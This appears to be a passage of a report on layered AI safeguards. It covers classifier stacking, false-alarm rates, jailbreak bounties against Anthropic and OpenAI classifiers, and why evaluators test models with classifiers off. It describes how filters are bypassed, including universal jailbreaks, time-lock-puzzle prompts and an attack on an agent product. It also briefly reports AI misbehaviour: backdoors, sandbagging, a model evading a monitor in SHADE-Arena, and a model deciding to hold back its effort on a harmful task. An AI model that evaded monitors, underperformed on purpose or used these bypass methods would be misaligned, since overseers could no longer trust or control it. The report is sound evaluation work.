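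Layers with a common origin can also miss the same attacks. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that an input that fools a model may also fool a judge from the same model family, and that two classifiers that can't parse Telugu in Latin letters will both miss attacks written that way. The problem may be getting worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and check software, cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Anthropic has fine-tuned small Claude models into classifiers that guard larger ones, so it has particular reason to measure how often both fail on the same input.

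A layer adds no protection when an attack bypasses it. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical detection rates for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the model. If a user types the instructions, the model resists 60% of the time, the input classifier catches 70% and the output classifier catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. If the instructions are in a document that the model retrieves, the input classifier rarely checks them, and 42% get through the same three layers.

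The company itself can cause alignment training and classifiers to fail together. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to spend money or give up performance for safety among the conditions under which many techniques fail. A company that is losing customers to a more permissive rival could weaken its alignment training and raise its classifiers' thresholds in the same month.

Layers can also interfere with one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked six safeguards separately and predicted, from the share of harmful requests that succeeded against all six, that 47% would get through the whole stack. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57% succeeded. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so stacking still helped, but less than half as much as predicted. The prediction can fail partly because some safeguards rewrite the prompt or change how the model answers, which changes what later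 safeguards receive.

### Many attempts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, the figure for three independent layers, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If *p* is 2.05%, 34 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. A program can send that many prompts in a few minutes unless the company limits or bans the account.

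Real attempts aren't independent. The formula overstates the success of an attacker who sends the same prompt 1,000 times, since this mostly repeats the same failure, and understates the success of one who learns from each refusal and changes the next prompt.

One success also yields only one answer. An attacker who needed 30 answers and had a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would need 30,000 attempts on average, giving the company many chances to notice. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker searches once and then gets most of the answers on the first or second try. A low success rate per prompt is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one also knows how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, which attack tests on classifiers are meant to measure.

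### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose users have 10 million exchanges with a model, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones:

- harmful exchanges blocked: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- harmless exchanges blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Only 95 of about 5,095 blocks, or 1.9%, are correct. People who hear "95% accurate" tend to expect most blocks to be correct, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

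A false positive rate of 0.05% is realistic for a good system. Cunningham and colleagues' final design flagged 0.05% of queries during its month on real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. These figures include correct flags, but since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the total. At 0.38%, the system in the example would block about 38,000 harmless exchanges.

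With a fallback, one false alarm in 2,000 exchanges is a minor nuisance. But if the company closed accounts or called the police based on a single flag, it would be wrong 98% of the time, so it needs to review the logs first.

Research papers often test monitors at much higher rates of harm, which makes their alarms look more reliable. In *StepShield* (2026), the best monitor for rogue agents catches 95.4% of harmful cases, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. With 8.1% of the test cases harmful, the paper calculates that 60% of this monitor's alarms are real. At one harmful case in 100,000, the rate in the example above, only about one in 5,900 of its alarms would be real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also uses 8%, and acknowledges that this is a rate of malicious user queries, used as a proxy for the rate of model misbehaviour. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether language models can detect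 hidden manipulation in other models' answers, and found that the share of correct alarms had already fallen sharply at a rate of 5%.

The company therefore has to set its threshold using real traffic. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the best detector depended on the kind of test data. They also cite evidence that neural networks' scores tend to be overconfident, so a score of 0.99 may be wrong far more than 1% of the time.

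Stacking classifiers increases false positives if every layer can block on its own. Three classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges could together block up to 0.15%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the layers of their six-layer stack separately, at least one layer led to a refusal on 56% of harmless test prompts. The assembled stack refused 82%, so combining the layers caused refusals that no layer caused alone. The test prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would be refused less often.

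A cascade has the opposite effect. The second stage removes most of the first stage's false alarms, but an attack gets through if it fools either stage. If the first stage missed 5% of attacks and the second missed 5% of what reached it, the cascade would miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. A probe and the classifier behind it therefore count as one layer of defense. The trained model counts as another, since it can refuse a request regardless of what the cascade decides.

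### Arguments for separate layers

A separate classifier can stop a harmful answer no matter why the model wrote it, which helps because alignment training can fail in ways developers don't notice. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard alignment methods, even in combination, failed to remove a backdoor, which makes a model behave badly when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger made the model write a nerve agent recipe, an output classifier could still recognise the recipe.

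Having to get past both layers also constrains attackers. They have to get the model to help while hiding the purpose of that help from the classifier, and the disguise can make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks that combine a scattered question with a disguised answer. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of difficult science questions right, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. This difference matters because an attacker can keep looking for a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

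Separate layers are also easier to maintain. The company can repair a classifier without risking changing the model's other behavior, and it can test each layer alone and see which one failed.

The main objection is that a company that can easily switch its classifiers off can also do so by mistake or leave them off, as Anthropic did on its human feedback platforms. A company that trusts its classifiers may also put less effort into training, which would make the model less safe wherever the classifiers don't run. Both problems are reasons to train the model as if it might have to work without classifiers, but not reasons to merge the two layers. The company should also measure how often both layers miss the same attack, because separate software can still have the same blind spots.

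### Arguments against relying on the outer layer

Ball and colleagues make the most general argument against external filters, using a proof based on cryptography. In practice, a filter has to use less computation than the model it guards, or the company could just use the filter as its model. An attacker can exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a large, fixed amount of computation to open. The attacker locks a harmful request inside the puzzle. The model has enough computing power to open it and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

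Ball and colleagues prove that, if secure time-lock puzzles exist, then for any varied source of harmless prompts there is a model that attackers can exploit in this way. They also prove that for any model, there is another whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient output filter can tell apart from the original model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that judgement has to be part of the model itself.

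They concede that the models in their proofs are contrived. The theorems show that filtering can't work for every possible model, but not how well it works for Fable 5. Still, scattering a forbidden question through a computer program is a cruder version of the same idea. Exchange classifiers help against this because the question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reply.

The proof doesn't cover activation probes, because it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. If a model unlocks a harmful request, a probe may be able to detect this in the model's activations. The trained model can also refuse the request after unlocking it, which gives alignment training an advantage over any filter that can't unlock it.

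The theorem about output matters most when harm is hard to recognise even from the whole answer, as in the business plan that quietly drops certain clients. Output filtering is much easier when a knowledgeable reader can recognise the harm, as with a synthesis route for a nerve agent. Developers have mostly built blocking classifiers for recognisable harms of this kind, and they rely on training for much of the rest.

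## Attack tests of the classifiers

Developers have people and programs attack a classifier to find out how much work it takes to beat, because they can't work this out from theory. Some tests replay a fixed set of attack prompts and measure the share that succeed. In others, attackers adapt after each refusal, often in a bug bounty, where the company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. A bounty's main results are how many weaknesses people found and how long it took them.

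### The 2025 prototype

In the abstract of their paper, Sharma and colleagues report results for two different systems. One went through a 3,000-hour bounty that produced no universal jailbreak, and the other barely raises refusals. The system in the bounty was a prototype that screened for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product.

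Anthropic recruited the attackers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, and invited 405 of the 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic offered the attackers up to $15,000 to find a single way of prompting that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model compared each answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question, and the attacker's answer passed if it scored at least half as high.

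None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the helpful-only model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six, even with all their reports combined. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced its success to the bug that let text through after a flag.

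The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious. The researchers' mean estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate against participants' self-reported hours, which may have made it too high.

The scores probably overstate how much help the attackers got. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best reports mostly exploited the grading scheme, and many high-scoring answers would have helped a weapon builder much less than the helpful-only model's answers. But participants needed only half the detail to get paid, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, while more than 30 passed on the easiest, so a bounty with ten easy questions might have ended with a universal jailbreak.

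The researchers also estimated what partial success would be worth to someone following a long process. They assumed an attacker as good as their best participant, who gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and a partial one at the rest. If the process has ten steps and the attacker needs detailed help with every one, the chance of getting it all is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

They offer this kind of model only as an illustration. A real attacker could ask again about a step that failed, or look it up elsewhere.

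To see how much each layer contributed, the researchers took a random tenth of the bounty's prompts and ran them against four configurations.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with alignment training, no classifiers | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

A model without any training to refuse gave harmful answers to only 16% of the attacks. According to the researchers, the rate was this low because attackers had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards that many no longer asked for anything dangerous. Alignment training made little difference on these prompts, which people had written to get past refusals. It would make much more difference on a plain request for a nerve agent recipe.

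### The later 2025 version

The system that added 23.7% to running costs used smaller classifiers than the prototype and screened only for chemical weapons. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, an increase that Sharma and colleagues note was not statistically significant. The increase was larger on questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, which suggests that the lower figure was partly due to the narrower screening.

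Anthropic tested this version automatically. Its announcement says that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The paper reports the same reduction for 5,681 "held-out" attempts, which used methods that the researchers had kept out of the classifiers' training data. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that alignment training had not blocked.

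The 86% success rate applies only to jailbreaks that had already worked on a helpful-only model, because the researchers discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from one. This is why the figure is so much higher than the 14% in the bounty sample. A test like this is good for comparing two defences against the same attacks, but it can't show what happens when an attacker sees the defence and changes the attack.

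In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of its classifiers that screened for chemical weapons content online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. To win, they had to get detailed answers to eight questions, one per level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh.

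Anthropic judged only one of the four to have a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had to feed the model part of the last answer and rework the attack for some other questions. The other two got answers to all eight questions but didn't meet the contest's definition. This distinction might not matter to someone who wanted the eight answers.

In its 2026 summary of this work, Anthropic writes that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. The bounty in the paper found none, so Anthropic presumably means the public demo.

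The demo was easier to beat than a real product. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Participants averaged about 80 chats an hour, and on a live service, staff could have investigated users who kept triggering flags. Anthropic calculates that a better grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

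### The 2026 redesign

Further attacks showed that filters checking the prompt and answer separately missed harm that was visible only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues then ran bounties against four designs in turn, using eight questions about weapons each time. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

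| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, in the bottom row. Only one person found a high-risk weakness, after 30 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight questions, even at half the detail. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got all eight answers from the system with separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

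Whether the final design is harder to beat than the others is less certain than the table suggests, because one weakness is a very small count. Suppose it were exactly as weak as the separate classifiers. At 18.7 weaknesses per million, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average. If weaknesses turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none is:

*e*⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

There would be about a 12% chance of a result this good by luck alone. At the exchange classifier's rate, 1.8 discoveries would be expected, so finding only one would not be unusual. The real uncertainty is larger, because attempts by one person aren't independent and the researchers changed the questions and payments between bounties. The evidence better supports the claim that the final design is about as robust as the exchange classifier while using roughly a fortieth of the compute.

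Anthropic describes the final design's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with newer training and thresholds, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the redesign itself lowered the rate by about a third. The cascade of two classifiers refused even less than the final design. All of these rates are low enough that most users would never notice a refusal.

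### Fable 5's cyber safeguards

The tests so far concern weapons, where an attack succeeds if it gets enough dangerous text out of a chatbot. For cyber misuse, the attacker may need an agent to carry out many steps. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, rather than that the model lacked the skill.

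Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. If a universal jailbreak became public after that, the company planned to update the classifiers quickly. This is a modest aim for a product that anyone can use, and the plan depends on Anthropic hearing about the jailbreak.

The largest test by volume was a public bounty run with Gray Swan, a company that organises attack contests. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, which stood in for Fable 5 and had nearly the same classifiers. By June 5, 2026, they had made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two that each worked on only one task, both among the simpler tasks with legitimate uses. In a private bounty on Fable 5 itself, none of 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants found it so hard that Anthropic began paying them by the hour to keep them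 interested.

Anthropic admits that its test conditions made attacks harder. The attackers had no access to the programming interface, so they couldn't automate their attacks much, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A criminal with an ordinary developer account could automate attacks and rewind blocked conversations.

Anthropic's own automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, had more freedom. It could run the target model for up to 400 turns, go back after a block, and break a task into smaller pieces. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, each with its normal safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had harmless uses. The comparison is still strong evidence that the new classifiers block far more than the old ones, at least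 against this attacker.

Several outside firms also took part, mostly attacking a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs found one strategy that got the model to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed it against earlier safeguards and needed five more days to adapt it to the launch version. It also beat several simpler tasks, with jailbreaks that didn't carry over to others.
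- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established methods on a ransomware task and failed.
- ALICE found that the classifiers were inconsistent on borderline requests, but couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks.

Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested the final safeguards with single harmful questions, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 didn't comply with any of the questions.

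The UK's AISI got a different result when it tested the same launch safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The two findings are compatible because a classifier trained on a public list of attacks can stop all of them and still fail against a new one. AISI's result is more relevant to a company worried about skilled attackers.

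After about two more days, AISI's testers had extended the jailbreak to agents and could sometimes get an agent to take several malicious steps in a row. They couldn't yet get one to complete long tasks reliably, and were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic concludes that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The evidence at launch supported that for long attacks by an agent, but it's hard to call getting answers to single questions extremely difficult when it took experts a few hours.

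### How long experts need

AISI has tested several companies' safeguards and recorded how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. According to UKTN's summary of the report, *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable* (2025), the time rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that AISI found a way past each system it tested, and that protection varied between companies.

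A 40-fold increase is a large improvement and matters for people who give up easily, but it matters less for a criminal group, for whom seven hours is one working day. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, so only one person has to do the work.

According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's 2026 model, GPT-5.5. It drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. According to Digital Today, the work took about six hours.

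AISI warns against concluding that Anthropic's safeguards are several times stronger because it spent days on Fable 5 rather than those six hours. It states that the effort involved does not measure the relative robustness of Fable 5's safeguards or how they compare with others it has tested. AISI had little time with Fable 5 and spent part of it building tools, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

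Automation may also shorten these times. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying it on Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions and made limited progress with agents. That is encouraging for Anthropic, but a second team with five days may get less out of a new method than its inventors could.

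### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

This is mainly evidence about alignment training. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques and says in the system card that its jailbreak tests attack the main model without the classifiers it uses in production. The full product should therefore be harder to break than 91.5% suggests, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

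The comparison with Sol also somewhat overstates Astra's advantage. For the fixed tests in the system card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers.

Another test lets the attacker change strategy in response to the model's answers. For a budget of *n* attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all *n*. This is a much harder standard, because if 8.5% of independent attempts succeeded, an attacker with eight attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

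Newer Astra results don't update these figures. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network in an AISI test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the test measured their hacking skill, not how well the classifiers would have stopped them.

### Why "none found" doesn't mean "none exists"

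An attack test shows how much effort certain people put in, with the tools they had, in the time allowed. Totals such as 1,736 hours can overstate that effort because they add up everyone's time. For example, if a universal jailbreak takes a skilled person 100 hours of continuous work, 200 people who each give up after ten hours would spend 2,000 hours and find nothing. One determined expert could still find the jailbreak in under three working weeks.

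If *n* independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. For the 2,000 failed submissions in the private Fable 5 bounty, that upper limit is 0.15%, or about one in 670. But the calculation applies only to further attempts of the same kind by similar people, not to an attacker who can automate the search or who has an idea that none of the participants had.

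The bounty results alone made Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers look safer than it was. No single jailbreak in the bounty got the model to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Test results also go out of date, so a test from June is poor evidence about a product in December unless someone has kept testing it. A company can train its classifiers on each attack it learns of, and OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks to check that its newer models still resist them. Attackers also learn, which makes a classifier less effective if nobody updates it.

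Developers have to run many of these tests themselves because they know the system best and can test it before release. They also choose the tasks, decide how much access attackers get, set the threshold for success, and have a product to launch. These choices and incentives can distort a result even when the developer is honest. Of four complete sets of answers in Anthropic's public demo, one met its definition of a universal jailbreak and one was borderline. Anthropic's bounty rules also barred automated attacks on Fable 5. Outsiders can weigh the effects of the definition and the rules because Anthropic disclosed both.

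Outside testers find flaws that developers miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two new security flaws, which it at first thought were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. It later combined them with an attack on the agent itself and got past those protections about half the time. This would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which a test of the classifiers alone would not have revealed.

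Outside tests also have limits. The developer usually decides what testers can access and for how long, and it pays the commercial testing firms. AISI tested Fable 5 at its own discretion but had only a short window before the launch. Anthropic published AISI's interim findings as a statement in its system card. A stronger check would give testers weeks with the final system, full use of the programming interface and freedom to choose their own tasks, and would let them publish what they found, including the failures.

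## Why evaluators switch classifiers off

An attack test measures how well a product's safeguards hold. Evaluators also need to know what the model could do if those safeguards failed, so they have to test it without its classifiers.

### A blocked answer looks like a failed one

A capability test counts the tasks a model completes, so if a classifier stops the model partway through a task, that task counts as a failure even if the model was about to succeed. On ExploitBench, which tests models on attacking known browser flaws, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. If every flag ended the attempt, at most three attempts (0.7%) could succeed, and a model that could exploit every flaw would score almost the same as one that could exploit none.

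If a weaker model takes over when a classifier fires, the score mostly reflects the weaker model. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber tests, so it treated Fable 5's cyber performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make the same point about commercial products in general. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they write that safeguards on the released product can hide the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that caps on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too little data for a statistically significant result.

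AISI says it tests under "deliberately permissive conditions" mainly because it wants to know the most a model can do, including whether someone could use it for cyberattacks. It also gave the agents in its July 2026 exercise open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI describes both choices as common practice in tests of advanced models.

### Some people will get past the classifiers

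Evaluators who test a model with its classifiers on also learn little about what people could do with the model without them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, describe how an attacker could bypass the classifiers by using a jailbreak, stealing the weights, or misusing a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a company's model further on their own examples. Companies check those examples for harmful content, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers easily got around the checks.

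In its risk assessment, Anthropic judges that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not currently believe that such states are prioritizing this. If one succeeded, the refusals that Fable 5's classifiers produce would not indicate what that state could do with Mythos 5.

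Anthropic gives two reasons for running its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The first is that the abilities of the underlying model matter most for its risk assessment. The second is that customers with trusted access use the model without some of its classifiers.

A score with classifiers on also goes out of date when the company changes the classifiers. For example, Anthropic's August update changed how much Fable 5 blocked, so the results of a biology test of the June version no longer applied. The update would not have affected the results of a test with the classifiers off.

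### Developers choose the safeguards after the test

Anthropic's risk assessment begins with capability tests, which it compares with thresholds for catastrophic harm. It then decides what protection the model needs. For Mythos 5, it used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- The lower threshold concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one. Anthropic could not say with full confidence that Mythos 5 had crossed it, but treated it as if it had. The measures it applied include live classifiers, a bug bounty and security against weight theft.
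- The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but found the judgement much less clear than for earlier models, so it released Fable 5 with additional biology classifiers.

If Anthropic had run these tests with effective classifiers on, the model would have looked harmless, and the company might have concluded that it didn't need the classifiers.

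The cyber assessment followed the same order. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, in which a model still needs people to complete large operations, but still judged the results strong enough to justify blocking offensive work in the public version.

### What evaluators remove

Switching off the classifiers is enough if the model will attempt the task. If its training makes it refuse, evaluators need a helpful-only version as well. Anthropic used both approaches for Mythos 5, depending on how harmful the task looked.

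| Test of Mythos 5 | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Final model, classifiers off |
| Expert red teaming and trials of how much the model helps people plan chemical or biological attacks | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests of skills relevant to new biological weapons | Final model |
| Exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Final model |

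The last two needed no helpful-only version because their tasks are harmless in themselves. One automated test had the model predict which altered virus shells would still package DNA, which is also a problem in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a weapon, but nothing in the task would prompt a refusal. In the crop exercise, biologists used the model to plan a defence against a rice disease. By contrast, Anthropic found that ordinary models sometimes refuse its tests on known biological weapons, which lowers their scores.

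Making a helpful-only model can take extra work. A developer may train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. Bowen and colleagues point out that no version without refusals then exists until the developer makes one for testing. Anthropic makes its own by training the refusals away. Test results from that model may therefore not match the released model's exactly. Testing the released model with its classifiers off avoids this problem.

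Developers have also used imprecise names for these versions. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta described models in one of its cyber studies as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Anthropic used to test a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it refused. Bowen and colleagues propose a minimum standard, under which the test version complies with every request it can fulfil.

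### When a helpful-only model hesitates

The helpful-only Mythos 5 came close to that standard but showed traces of its old training. Anthropic checked 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version working on known biological weapons, 500 from the final model on cyber tasks, and 240 from the final model on AI research. Claude Mythos Preview scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusing, giving deliberately wrong answers or holding back. A researcher then read every transcript that scored above 1 for these signs, or above 3 for generally worrying behaviour.

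Only nine transcripts met either condition, and eight of them came from the helpful-only model, about 0.5% of its sample. In six, the model considered refusing but decided to make a proper effort. In the other two, the task was to design DNA fragments that would form a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The model's reasoning showed it did not intend to try very hard to evade the checks. Anthropic couldn't tell whether this had made the answers worse, because better evasion makes the fragments harder to assemble, and models also accept weaker evasion for purely technical reasons.

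In the ninth transcript, a model turned down an unfair shortcut on a programming task. None of the 500 cyber transcripts contained a refusal, which suggests that leaving the final model's refusal training in place did little to lower its cyber scores.

Anthropic concluded that the hesitation added some uncertainty to its biology results but probably had no significant effect. In the cases it found, the model still did the work, with no material drop in quality. The model also tended to point out the limits of its own answers, so Anthropic expects that the experts in its red teaming would have noticed any reluctance and overcome it. Several of the results Anthropic relied on most also came from tasks with no obvious harm, such as the crop exercise.

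The last argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the model's intentions correctly. The other two assume that a model holding back will leave some sign of it in the text. Anthropic calls the review lightweight, and the sample did not include the sessions with human experts, where it matters most to judge correctly whether the model held back.

Anthropic also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of the helpful-only model to see whether removing the refusals had changed it in other ways. The model still rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The largest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views. For example, it would help with misuse after acknowledging that an AI shouldn't.

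### Elicitation

Even a model that does not refuse a request may perform below its best. Elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities through better prompts, more time and attempts, further training, or better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work).

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since superseded. On a cyber benchmark, the model could exploit only 5% of a set of memory flaws. When another team gave it new scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

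The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 41% in five attempts and 99.5% in fifty. An evaluator who allowed one attempt could easily record a failure on a task that a patient attacker would complete.

A more recent example is Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5 on SHADE-Arena, where a model has to finish an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a monitoring model. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could see its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task there despite instructions not to. Anthropic then used an automated search to find a better instruction to add to the prompt, and the success rate rose to 9.2%. The company concluded that the first result had substantially underestimated the model.

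According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), AI companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must also match it to what likely attackers could do and to how people will use the model. This can include adjusting the tools, the prompts, and the amount of computing the model may use on a task.

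### Why a low score isn't a ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart argue that capability tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because someone may always find a better way to elicit them. A model that writes a working exploit during a test can write exploits. If it fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found how to elicit it, and no known method reliably distinguishes the two.

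Switching off the classifiers removes only one of the causes of low scores, so a classifiers-off score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do under the test's conditions. Even that bound may not fully apply outside the test, since the test tasks may be easier or harder than real ones.

A model could also score lower because of sandbagging, where it recognises a test and does badly on purpose, for instance to avoid the extra restrictions that a strong result would bring. Anthropic saw no concerning cases of this in the final Mythos 5. Evaluators can fine-tune a model on examples of good work, which may force it to show its real ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known kinds of cyberattack, but point out that there are no examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

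For misuse by people, evaluators don't need a true upper bound on a model's abilities. They only have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, so that they find those abilities first. Classifiers-off and helpful-only testing give them an advantage, because an ordinary attacker has to spend time on jailbreaks and may get worse answers to disguised requests. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs this way, but perhaps not a state with large resources and its own specialists. Evaluators would also lose this advantage if someone stole the model's weights.

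This argument doesn't cover harm a model might do on its own initiative, because the model could use an ability that neither the evaluators nor any attacker had managed to bring out.

### Who can switch the classifiers off

The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so outside evaluators can disable them only if the developer agrees. AISI describes itself as a trusted testing partner that can turn the classifiers off in its tests. Anthropic gives some other outside testers a version of the model without harmlessness training, a version with it, or both.

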